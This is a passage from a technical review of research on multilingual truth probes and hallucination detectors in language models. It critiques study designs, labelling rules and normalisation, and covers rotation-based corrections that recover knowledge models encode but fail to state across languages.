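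An offset between the languages could also be responsible. It can't lower the AUROC of a linear probe, but these detectors have a hidden layer. Suppose a hidden unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If wrong and correct answers in English give inputs of −1 and 1, the outputs are 0 and 1, and the unit separates them. If an offset of −5 moves the Urdu inputs to −6 and −4, both outputs are 0 and the unit can no longer separate them. Shifting the Urdu mean to match the English mean would have fixed this with almost no extra work, but Datta and colleagues report no such correction.

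The models have a signal of uncertainty that carries over between languages. Datta and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which needs no training. It samples 20 answers to a question, groups those with similar meanings and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. On factual recall in Urdu, it averages 0.66, against 0.54 for the English-trained detector, and it outperforms the detector in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and language. Sampling is therefore a better choice than this detector for a language with no labelled answers, although it requires generating 20 extra answers per question.

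### Pooled training

Training one detector on all the languages together restores its performance to about that of detectors trained on each language separately. In Urdu, AUROC on factual recall rises from 0.54 to 0.78. A single detector can therefore serve every language, as long as the training data includes labelled answers in each one.

As with any joint training, success here is weak evidence for a shared signal, because a network with 256 hidden units can learn a separate rule for each language and use the language to choose between them. It could even solve the example of the reversed signal, which no single threshold could. On factual recall, the pooled detectors also had about five times as much training data as detectors trained on one language, yet they were no better. If the languages shared one signal, examples in German and Bengali might have helped in Urdu, although about 2,000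 Urdu examples may already have been enough.

Datta and colleagues did not test the detector on a language left out of its training. They also do not mention keeping all language versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split, so a pooled detector may have been trained on a test question in another language.

The same uncertainty about training data makes *MultiHaluDet* hard to interpret. It reports AUROCs on translated question-answering data for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Across both models and two datasets, these are about 0.98 in English, 0.95 to 0.96 in French, 0.86 to 0.89 in Bangla and 0.73 to 0.79 in Amharic. If the detector were trained only on English, the French scores would be among the strongest transfer results for any truth-related label.

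The paper's scores can't count as evidence that the detector transfers across languages, because the paper doesn't specify which languages were in the training folds. It describes the multilingual data as the union of the English set and its translations, and uses five-fold cross-validation. If the folds mixed languages, the detector may have trained on the target language and even on other translations of the same test question. The phrase "without requiring language-specific fine-tuning" refers to the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and doesn't specify the detector's training languages.

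The model being tested also did not write the answers. In one dataset, the correct answers come from the original benchmark and the wrong ones from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The label is therefore closer to whether a statement is true than to whether the model answered correctly. It also matches the source of the answer, so a detector could score well by recognising Gemma's style. A classifier trained only on the wording would show how much this matters.

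### Detectors that read changes between layers

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on English and on Arabic separately, then tested each on the other language. The questions were 772 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, which GPT-4o translated into Arabic and the researchers corrected. Six models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters answered them. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched a bilingual human's on 91% of a sample of 180.

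| Model | English on English | Arabic on English | Arabic on Arabic | English on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Each column gives AUROC, with the training language first. For Phi-4-mini, changing the training language makes almost no difference in either direction. For Aya, an English detector works nearly as well on Arabic as an Arabic one does, but an Arabic detector loses 26 points on English. Averaged over the six models, transfer lowers AUROC by 12 points from English to Arabic and by 13 in the other direction.

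Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a broad range of languages align them better than models focused on Arabic. The two Arabic-focused models, ALLaM and SILMA, do score lowest when a detector trained on English is applied to Arabic. But the drop from the score of the model's own Arabic-trained detector is slightly larger for Ministral, a multilingual model, than for ALLaM, so results from six models aren't enough to confirm the suggestion.

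The test sets are also small. Each has 193 questions, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.04, so SILMA's 0.43 on Arabic is below chance but not clearly so. The paper's error margins are smaller because they cover only the variation between random seeds used to train the detector.

#### What the features measure

For their detectors, Alansari and colleagues take the activations at every second layer and measure how much they change from one selected layer to the next, using cosine similarity and a distance between distributions. They do the same for attention and add statistics of the model's confidence, such as the lowest probability of any chosen token in the answer. A small network then classifies the answer from these numbers rather than from a direction in the residual stream.

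Such features could transfer even if the truth directions were unrelated. Suppose the Arabic activations were the English ones with their coordinates shuffled in the same way at every layer. The cosine similarities between layers would be identical in the two languages, so a detector using them would transfer perfectly, but an English truth direction would probably be useless in Arabic. The good result for Phi-4-mini is therefore evidence that errors affect processing similarly in both languages, but it is not direct evidence that the languages share a truth direction.

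Alansari and colleagues trained a detector for SILMA's errors on English and tested it on Arabic. With only the changes in activations between layers, its AUROC was 0.32, about four standard errors below chance. With only attention and confidence features, it was 0.75, close to the 0.79 of a detector trained on Arabic with the same features. So SILMA has a usable signal in both languages, but the changes between layers that accompany errors in English tend to accompany correct answers in Arabic. Datta and colleagues imagined this kind of reversal, though in different features.

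#### Separate normalisation for each language

Before testing transfer, Alansari and colleagues rescaled every feature separately in each language because token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic. They replaced each value with its rank and mapped the ranks onto a normal distribution, so answers of median confidence received the same value in Arabic and English.

This removes differences in average level and spread, so those can't cause the remaining losses. It can't repair a reversed feature, because it keeps the values in the same order. It also requires a batch of answers in the target language, but not their labels. The same-language detectors used ordinary scaling instead, so the columns differ in normalisation as well as language. That makes a difference as small as Phi-4-mini's impossible to interpret.

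#### Questions written in Arabic

The English detectors' transfer doesn't seem to depend on wording that survives translation, which could again make transfer look too easy. Alansari and colleagues also tested these detectors on HalluScore, a set of questions written independently in Arabic. The average AUROC was 0.65, slightly higher than the 0.63 on the translated questions.

This test is fragile for some of the models because they answered so few questions correctly. Phi-4-mini's same-language detector has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.77% with no variation between seeds. A detector that labeled all 206 test answers as wrong would get exactly this score if 197 of them were wrong. The AUROC would then be based on only nine correct answers, and the same calculation gives twelve for Aya.

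### Mixed Hindi and English

The highest transfer scores come from *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, which tested linear probes on Hinglish. Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each read a passage and answered a question about it. The researcher trained probes on 1,190 English or 2,242 Hindi items and tested them on 2,242 Hinglish items. The probes used activations from the last token of either the prompt or the answer. English-trained probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94, and Hindi-trained probes had 0.94 to 0.99.

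The labels here show whether an answer is faithful to the passage, so if a passage wrongly placed Lyon in Poland, "Poland" would be the faithful answer. The passage also contains the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. A probe that detects failures to use the passage may not detect the memory failures that Datta and colleagues measure with their recall tasks.

#### Items that appear on both sides

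The study made the Hinglish items from the Hindi ones by replacing some of the nouns, verbs and other content words in the passages and questions with English words from a dictionary, aiming for 40%. A Hindi-trained probe had therefore already trained on a close version of every Hinglish test item.

In four of the six combinations of model and token position, the Hindi-trained probe did better on Hinglish than the Hinglish-trained probe. One plausible reason is that the Hindi-trained probe's training items overlap with the Hinglish test items, whereas the study used cross-validation to test the Hinglish-trained probe on items it had not seen. Another plausible reason, and the only one the study considers, is that the Hindi and Hinglish versions share Hindi grammar. Testing the Hindi-trained probe on Hinglish versions of items it had not seen in Hindi would separate the two explanations.

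The English-trained probes are less exposed to this problem, since only about half of the Hinglish items have an English counterpart. Surprisingly, for every model and position, they score higher on Hinglish than English probes do on English, where scores range from 0.76 to 0.89, so something must make Hinglish answers unusually easy to classify.

#### Does the label record the answer's language?

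The models give far fewer faithful answers in Hindi than in English. Llama answers 86% of the English questions faithfully and 24% of the Hindi ones. Qwen drops from 82% to 3%, and Mistral from 61% to under 1% (17 of 2,242 Hindi answers). Mistral's Hindi rate is implausibly low for a task where the passage contains the answer. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, the same version of Mistral named 20% of capitals correctly in Hindi with no passage.

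The labelling rule may be responsible. The study calls an answer faithful if its words overlap enough with the reference answer, as measured by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) ≥ 0.5,

where P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. A correct answer in English has no words in common with a Hindi reference, so it scores 0 and counts as a hallucination. The prompt was in English and asked for a short answer without specifying a language. Datta and colleagues found that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, and wrote prompts in each language to prevent it.

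If this happened often, the labels for Hindi and Hinglish partly record whether the model answered in Hindi. A probe could detect that very easily, since a linear classifier can identify the language of a text at almost every layer. This would explain why probes reach 0.89 to 0.99 in Hindi and Hinglish but less in English, and why the best Hindi-trained probe for Mistral at the end of the prompt used layer 2, which is very early for a judgment about whether an answer fits a passage. This is an inference, because the study does not report the language of the answers.

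English-trained probes can't have learned this cue from the English data if all the answers there were in English. They may have learned a related one, because the rule also penalises long answers. If the reference is "France" and the model writes "Lyon is in France", precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination. A probe that detects full sentences would do well in English, and also in Hinglish if the models tended to write full sentences in English and short phrases in Hindi. Repeating the test on Hindi answers of similar length would show how much of the signal remains.

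A Mistral probe trained on Hindi has only 17 positive examples (faithful answers), and the Hinglish test set has about as few. Even if the labels are sound, an AUROC of 0.99 from so few cases is much less certain than the same score from a balanced set.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The table compares the studies that clearly trained and tested in different languages. All of the figures are for detectors trained on English.

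| Study | What the detector reads | Label | AUROC in the target language | Same-language AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues, recall | Final layer, start of the answer | Response contains the reference | 0.54–0.64 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Datta and colleagues, multiple choice | Final layer, start of the answer | Chosen letter is correct | 0.61–0.74 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Alansari and colleagues | Changes between layers, attention, confidence | GPT-4o's judgment | 0.43–0.78 | 0.65–0.79 |
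| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* | Best layer for English, end of the prompt or answer | Word overlap with the reference | 0.88–0.94 | 0.89–0.98 |

The choice of layer is an obvious possible explanation. Probes for false premises transferred best from the middle layers and less well from later ones, and Datta and colleagues used only the last layer. They chose it because earlier work had found no gain from other layers, but a layer can work as well as any other within one language and still transfer poorly between languages.

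Transfer from late layers may suffer mainly where the next word depends on the language, rather than from depth alone. In the Hinglish study, an English-trained probe reached 0.93 on Qwen's second-to-last layer, using the last token of the answer. At that point the model is about to end its turn, whatever the language. The multiple-choice results also fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because there are doubts about the Hinglish labels.

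Labels could explain the high scores for Hinglish, and they may also affect the other studies. Alansari and colleagues count "I don't know" as a correct answer, so their detectors may partly detect refusals, which could well look alike in English and Arabic. Datta and colleagues' rule marks refusals as wrong. Their labels also contain more errors outside English, which lowers the score of any detector that doesn't learn those errors.

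A lack of separate normalisation for each language could explain part of the failure on factual recall, because those detectors had a hidden layer and no correction for the language offset. It can't be the only cause of failed transfer in general, because SILMA's detector failed even with separate normalisation. Item overlap could raise the scores of Hindi-trained probes on Hinglish, but it explains little about the scores of English-trained probes.

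The kinds of mistake may also differ between languages. The models answer 79% of the recall questions correctly in English, so their English errors probably concern mostly obscure places. In Urdu they answer 30% correctly, so they must also get many better-known places wrong. An English detector that had learned to recognise obscure places would miss these errors. Testing it only on places the models get right in English would show whether this matters.

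No study has varied these factors one at a time. The recall questions of Datta and colleagues would suit such an experiment because they cover four scripts and their label errors have been measured. The experiment would fit linear probes at every layer, at the start and end of the answer, and compare scores with and without a mean shift. It would keep all versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split and leave one language out of training each time. A high AUROC in the omitted language at a middle layer would mean the failure on recall came from where and how the detectors read the activations. If AUROC in the omitted language stayed near 0.55 at every layer while same-language probes worked, the models' signals for their own errors would differ between languages much more than their signals for false premises do.

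## When the model encodes a truth it does not state

A truth probe is most useful when it detects information the model's own answers leave out. Among the models Ahmad and colleagues tested, the most extreme case was Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, where the model's verdicts had an AUROC of only 0.523 and a probe reached 0.871. In English, the model's verdicts reached 0.857.

Their explanation is that the model encodes truth in both languages but in different orientations, and that its output is tuned to the English orientation. To test this, they rotated the Arabic activations towards the English ones while the model was running, and the AUROC of its answers rose to 0.841. This is strong evidence of unstated knowledge in this model, but unstated knowledge explains much less in most of the larger models they tested.

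### Threshold, direction or missing knowledge

A probe can beat a model's answers for several reasons. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, distinguish three:

- **Misplaced threshold.** The model's output scores rank the items correctly, but nearly all of them fall on the same side of the line between the two answers.
- **Misaligned read-out.** A probe separates the items, but the output scores don't rank them, because the direction that determines the answer misses the truth signal.
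- **Nothing encoded.** The probe fails too.

The main example is a misplaced decision threshold. Qwen3 0.6B had to decide whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model always answered YES, so its accuracy was 50%. Even so, its YES score minus its NO score tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. Subtracting one fitted constant from this difference raised accuracy to 81%, so most of what the probe found was already in the model's output.

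A misplaced threshold can't explain Llama's 0.523 in Arabic, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. As a formula, the read-out is

s = u·h_L, with u = w_TRUE − w_FALSE,

where h_L is the final activation at the position where the model has to answer, and w_TRUE and w_FALSE are the rows of the output matrix for the two words.

A score near chance can also have a trivial cause. DeepSeek 67B at first scored an AUROC of 0.501 in Chinese because a faulty tokenizer deleted all the Chinese text and left the model with an empty prompt. With a working tokenizer, it scored 0.855. Ahmad and colleagues then checked every prompt for every model. The Arabic result for Llama can't have this cause, because a probe found the truth of the claims in the model, which it could not have done if the claims had never reached the model.

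### Splitting the English lead

Across the eight models, the read-out has an average AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other seven languages, a lead of 0.046 before rounding. Let R be the AUROC of the read-out and P that of the best probe, with E for English and X for the other languages. The lead then splits into two parts:

R_E − R_X = (P_E − P_X) + [(P_X − R_X) − (P_E − R_E)].

The term in round brackets measures how much weaker the truth signal is outside English, and averages 0.026. The term in square brackets measures how much more of the signal the read-out loses outside English than in English, and averages 0.021.

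Subtracting the English loss corrects for the probes' unfair advantage, provided that advantage is about the same in every language. Each probe trains on 750 labelled claims from the same templates as the test claims, while the model answers with no such training. Even in English, the probe beats the read-out by 0.066.

The averages hide large differences between models. The two parts in this table are calculated from the AUROCs that Ahmad and colleagues report for each model. The last column gives the English lead after their correction.

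| Model | English lead | Weaker encoding | Poorer read-out | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.004 |
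| DeepSeek 67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 | −0.003 |

Most of the read-out loss comes from the two smallest models. In Llama 3.3 70B, almost all of a small lead comes from weaker encoding. Villuri and colleagues saw a similar trend in English, where the probe's advantage over the output scores fell from 0.076 in Qwen3 0.6B to 0.008 in Qwen3 8B.

The odd figures for DeepSeek probably come from an averaging error. Its seven read-out scores outside English average 0.830, but the summary gives 0.861, which is the average without Arabic, its poor score of 0.642. If the probe's average includes Arabic, the row compares an average over seven languages with an average over six. Including Arabic throughout would raise DeepSeek's lead to 0.045 and the average lead to about 0.050, divided almost equally between encoding and read-out. The general conclusion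 still holds, but the exact split depends on whether DeepSeek's Arabic read-out score is included.

Srey and colleagues provide an independent check on the size of the drop. The alternative score that did best in Hindi and Thai compares the probabilities of "True" and "False", which ranks statements the same way s does. On Xiao and colleagues' translated statements, this score had an AUROC of 0.744 in English and 0.70 to 0.72 in five other European languages. Its drop from English to Hindi and Thai is more than twice the average drop that Ahmad and colleagues found. Srey and colleagues fitted no probes, so their results can't show how much of that larger drop is a read-out failure.

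### Rotating activations towards English

Ahmad and colleagues call their correction RoSh, because it combines a rotation with a shift. For Arabic, it works as follows at a given layer:

1. Run 750 claims through the model in both languages and record the activation at the position where it has to answer.
2. Subtract each language's mean, μ_A for Arabic and μ_E for English. Put the results in two matrices, A and B, in which the same row holds the same claim.
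3. Compute M = AᵀB and, from its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the rotation R = UVᵀ, as before.
4. When the model reads a new Arabic claim, replace its activation h with (h − μ_A)R + μ_E and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The third step solves what mathematicians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to find the distance-preserving matrix R that brings AR as close as possible to B. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966. The squared distance is

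‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM),

where tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first two terms don't depend on R, because R changes no lengths, so the best R is the one that makes tr(RᵀM) largest. This trace can't exceed the sum of M's singular values, and UVᵀ reaches that maximum. The solution may include a mirror reflection, which also preserves every distance.

In the toy example from the start of the report, where truth lies along the first coordinate in English and the second in Arabic, M has the rows (0, −4) and (16, 0). Its singular values are 16 and 4, and R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the quarter turn that aligned the two languages. R uses the directions in which the two languages vary together but not the values 16 and 4, because a rotation never stretches one direction more than another.

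To choose the layers, Ahmad and colleagues tried every second or third layer between 15% and 97% of the model's depth. They fitted a rotation at each on half of the 750 claims and measured the model's AUROC on the other half. They kept the best layer, then repeated the search with that correction in place until they had three layers. For Arabic in Llama 3.2 3B, these were layers 16, 20 and 14 of 28. They then scored the corrected model once on 750 other claims not used to fit the rotations or choose the layers.

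### Results and controls

The correction improved the read-out in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language, and the largest loss was 0.005. Ahmad and colleagues report that it closed 75% of the English lead on average. That figure excludes Arabic for DeepSeek, and including it lowers the portion closed from 80% to about 22% for DeepSeek and to about 68% on average. Accuracy in languages other than English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. Among claims a model judged correctly in English, the share it misjudged in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%.

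Rotating towards English helped most in the two small models. Besides the gain for Arabic in Llama, Portuguese in Mistral 7B rose from 0.646 to 0.896. Other weak cases improved less, with Arabic rising from 0.585 to 0.674 in Mistral 7B and from 0.642 to 0.658 in DeepSeek. The rotation evidently does not fix poor Arabic results in every model.

Ahmad and colleagues also ran altered versions of the method at the same layers. The table gives the average AUROC across languages other than English. Its figures for the full method and the uncorrected model are slightly lower than in the main results, probably because they include DeepSeek's Arabic scores.

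| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.853 |
| Rotation without the shift | 0.844 |
| Shift without the rotation | 0.834 |
| No correction | 0.820 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| Fitted rotation at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted on scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

The rotation alone gives about three quarters of the gain, and the shift alone gives over two fifths. Their effects overlap, so the shares add up to more than the whole.

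Ahmad and colleagues stress the scrambled-pair control most, and the fitted rotation beat all three scrambled versions in every model. However, this control is easy to beat. Scrambling the pairs within English lowered the English score from 0.870 to 0.660, so a rotation fitted on mismatched claims damages the activations whether or not the languages differ. The result shows that some correspondence between the pairs is necessary, but not how detailed it has to be. A stricter control would pair each Arabic claim with a different English claim that has the same template and truth value. If that worked as well as the full method, the rotation would depend on the type of claim and its truth, not on what each claim says.

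Reversing the map is more informative. When Ahmad and colleagues moved English activations towards the other languages, the English score fell from 0.870 to 0.842. So the later layers seem to work best with activations in the English orientation, as the explanation predicts.

### How far the results support hidden knowledge

Because a rotation and a shift lose no information, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that any gain must come from information the model already had but failed to read out. That reasoning is sound for the activation they correct, but the model's answer also depends on other activations. Later attention blocks still bring in information from the rest of the prompt, and rotating the activation may change what they bring in. The correction might therefore help the model recall a fact as well as state a verdict it has already reached. The corrected read-out is still 0.051 below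 the probe on average, so better recall isn't needed to explain the gains, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

The correction also added 0.036, more than the 0.021 read-out loss specific to other languages that it was meant to fix. So it must recover some of the loss that also occurs in English, which Ahmad and colleagues left uncorrected. Portuguese in Mistral 7B ended 0.062 above English. Closing 75% of the lead therefore doesn't mean that 75% of it was a read-out failure, because a better read-out partly compensates for the weaker encoding, which remains.

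#### Truth labels

Fitting the rotation doesn't require truth labels, but choosing the layers does. A lucky choice of layers can't inflate the results, because the final test uses new claims. Needing labels is also a small practical burden, since parallel claims have the same truth value in every language and English labels are enough. But the results don't show that the rotation would help at layers chosen without labels. Applying the fitted rotation at the wrong layer made the models worse than no correction, although that control is unduly harsh because the rotation was fitted to a different layer.

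Truth also enters the fitting indirectly, because half of the claims in each language are false and the difference between true and false is part of what the rotation aligns. The fitting and test claims come from the same 18 templates, and almost three quarters of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. Ahmad and colleagues describe the set as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but every template they list is for encyclopedic facts. Fitting the rotation on claims about borders and testing it on claims about official languages would show whether it captures a general relation between Arabic and English or only one specific to these sentences.

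#### English verdict words

Because the required answers are English words in every language, a model might encode that an Arabic claim is false but link that information only weakly to an English word. Villuri and colleagues found that such links can be very fragile. When they replaced the two answer words with the letters A and B, one order of the options gave Qwen3 4B an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The same model reached 0.979 with ordinary words.

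Moving Arabic activations to where the English ones lie would strengthen a weak connection to the English verdict words. The model would still have had knowledge it didn't state, but the prompt would have caused part of the failure. Rerunning the test with Arabic verdict words would show how much of Llama's failure remains.

#### Languages and models

None of the eight languages is low-resource, so the study can't show whether a model holds unstated knowledge in Khmer or Yorùbá. If encoding weakens faster than the read-out as training text becomes scarce, a rotation would recover a smaller share of the gap in such languages. None of the models is newer than January 2025, and the read-out loss was already close to zero in Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, so current frontier models may have almost none in these seven languages.

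### Why the unconstrained map did worse

The unconstrained map made the models' verdicts worse than they were without correction, although a similar map worked well for Xiao and colleagues' probes. The two results are compatible, mainly because a probe uses much less of an activation than a running model does.

With 750 pairs and at least 3,072 dimensions, a least-squares map has far more free parameters than the data can determine. It can match the claims it was fitted on almost perfectly and still distort new ones. Suppose the Arabic activations hardly vary along some direction, with a typical deviation of 0.1, and this happens to coincide with a deviation of 1 in the English activations. The map then multiplies deviations along that direction by 10, so a new claim's deviation of 0.5 becomes 5, while a rotation would leave its size at 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues added a small penalty that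 limits this stretching but doesn't prevent it.

Too few pairs can't be the whole explanation, because Xiao and colleagues found a few hundred sufficient. But their probe uses the mapped activation along only one direction. Errors in other directions don't affect its score, and the algebra of the map ensures that the probe's direction works well if the language has a readable signal at all. In a running model, every later layer uses the mapped activation along many directions. Some are unrelated to truth but necessary for a sensible answer, such as those that indicate the requested format. A map that is good enough for a probe can therefore still harm the model.

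The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the unconstrained map, because Ahmad and colleagues tested it at the layers they had chosen for the rotation and with only one penalty strength. It might have done better with layers chosen for it and a stronger penalty.

#### Adding to the activation instead of replacing it

An unconstrained map can help a running model if the original activation stays in place. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, fitted least-squares maps towards English on only 500 sentence pairs per language. At the last token of the prompt, they changed each layer's activation to

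h + αWh,

where W is the map and α is a number between −1 and 1, chosen on validation data for each language and task. In BLOOMZ 7B, this raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 65.2% on a test of cause and effect, and from 75.0% to 79.9% on a test of choosing the right ending for a story.

In directions where the fitting data doesn't vary, Wh is zero and this method leaves the activation unchanged, so it doesn't delete what the map can't predict. A small α also limits the damage from distorted directions. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activation with Wh, so their control doesn't test this method.

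*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides another counterexample. It used maps to carry steering vectors, which push a model's output in a chosen direction, from one model to another. The best unconstrained linear map worked better than a rotation, which achieved 81% to 92% of its effect. The rotation's advantage in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment thus depends on the data and on how they used the map.

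#### An older argument for rotations

Researchers preferred rotations for aligning languages well before they applied them inside language models. In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) worked with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. They compared two languages' vectors to maps of England drawn by two cartographers without a compass. Each map is correct but has an arbitrary orientation, so turning one makes it match the other.

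They also argued formally that if W maps English vectors to Italian ones, and its transpose Wᵀ maps Italian vectors back, then a round trip should return the original vector. This requires WᵀW to be the identity matrix, which means W preserves distances.

In their tests, the rotation's advantage over least squares depended on the quality of the word pairs. With a dictionary of 5,000 English words and their Italian translations, least squares found the right translation of a new word 34% of the time and the rotation 37%. When they instead used words spelled identically in both languages, which are not always translations of each other, least squares fell to 1%, while their full method, which combined the rotation with two other improvements, reached 40%.

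Noisy pairs may also have contributed to the unconstrained map's failure in the RoSh experiment. The experiment's translated claims come from templates that don't adjust the grammar, so the Polish version of "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria" has the wrong case ending.

### Hints about false premises

Xiao and colleagues used a different test of whether models fail to use what they encode. Their probes could detect questions with false premises in every language, so the researchers tested whether the models would answer such questions better after a hint that the premise might be false. The table gives the percentage of false-premise questions each model handled correctly.

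| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | 7B with hint | Qwen2.5 72B | 72B with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 36.1 | 45.6 | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Vietnamese | 19.7 | 44.2 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| Thai | 19.7 | 32.7 | 55.1 | 67.4 |
| Indonesian | 22.5 | 38.1 | 59.2 | 72.8 |
| Malay | 19.1 | 37.4 | 55.8 | 73.5 |
| Khmer | 8.2 | 11.6 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| Lao | 0.7 | 2.0 | 31.3 | 38.1 |

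The hint helped in every language. Xiao and colleagues conclude that when the models generate answers, they may underuse what they encode. They suggest that a probe could trigger a second attempt with a suitable hint.

Improvement after a hint is weaker evidence of unstated knowledge than improvement after a rotation, because a hint gives the model new information. Xiao and colleagues gave the hint only before questions with false premises, so it was always correct. A model that cannot recognise false premises could therefore improve by rejecting the premise of every question. Giving the same hint before questions with true premises would show whether the model rejects only false ones.

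Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the hint only moved a threshold. Villuri and colleagues found that adding four worked examples to the prompt, another common aid, raised the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B from 50% to 82%, but raised the AUROC of its scores only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples had mostly corrected the model's bias toward answering YES.

The hint experiment also gives no sign that the models have more trouble using what they encode outside English. In the 7B model, the hint added 11 points in English and an average of 12 in the other languages. In the 72B model, it added 14 in English and 11 elsewhere. If the models detected false premises equally well in all languages but used that information less outside English, the hint should have helped more in the other languages.

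The 7B model gained least in the languages where it was weakest. The percentages imply a set of 147 questions, so it improved in Lao from one correct answer to three. In Khmer, a probe trained on English classified 79% of premises correctly at the best layer of the related base model, yet the instruction-tuned model handled under 12% of the false-premise questions even with the hint. To handle these questions, the model has to recognise the false premise, know what is wrong with it, and say so in Khmer.

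### Producing an answer in another language

To answer an open question, the model has to find the right words in the target language, a step that true-or-false judgments avoid. *PolyFact* (2026) tracked how highly a model ranked the correct answer at each layer. In its Spanish example, "London" ranked high in the later layers but "Londres" did not, so the model had the right answer in English and failed to convert it. This kind of failure can't explain Llama's poor Arabic verdicts in the RoSh experiment, where the required words were English.

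Larger models also don't always output the facts they encode. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts it tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Letting the models reason first reduced the failures to 11% or 12%. A model may therefore fail many open questions even if the read-out on true-or-false claims is near-perfect.

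*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) found that putting the answer into words wasn't the main obstacle for models in low-resource languages. The study asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, 100 questions about Nigerian official statistics in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. It then repeated the questions in the four Nigerian languages but asked for the answers in English. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.9 points, depending on the language.

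Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of these facts. That is probably right for most of the questions, since the models averaged only 20% on them even in English. The low English score also limited how much a remedy could recover. Accuracy in Yorùbá was 9 points lower, so even a perfect remedy could have added only about 9 points.

Questions about the United Kingdom and the United States would be a better test. Average accuracy on these fell from about 50% in English to 27% in Yorùbá, so the models must know many answers in English that they don't give in Yorùbá. Afolabi and colleagues asked for English answers only on the Nigerian questions. If answering the Yorùbá questions about Britain and America in English recovered much of the lost accuracy, the models' difficulty would be in expressing the answer in Yorùbá. If accuracy didn't improve, the models would be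 failing earlier, at understanding the question or recalling the fact when asked in Yorùbá.

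## Changing factual answers across languages by intervening on the model

Probes can't show whether a model uses the same truth representation in two languages. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. The usual method is activation steering, which adds a vector v to the residual stream during a run, as Marks and Tegmark did in English:

h' = h + αv,

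where α sets the strength of the push.

### What a decisive test would need

Let v_E be the mean activation of true English statements minus the mean activation of false ones. A decisive test would add αv_E to the model's activations while it answers questions in German and check whether its answers become more truthful. Open questions suit this test better than true-or-false judgments, because adding the same vector for every statement tends to shift all the judgments towards TRUE, which would make the model wrong about more of the false statements.

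Inference-time intervention (ITI) is a common method for changing a model's factual answers in English. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes the procedure for TruthfulQA. The researcher fits a probe to each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. The researcher then shifts the activations of each selected head along that head's own truth direction at every token until the answer is complete. The evaluation scores answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, so noncommittal answers don't score well.

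A cross-lingual version would need several comparisons. Random vectors of the same length would show whether any vector of that length has the same effect. A truth vector fitted on German would show whether truth steering works in German at all. The test would also need a language-only vector, such as the offset between English and German.

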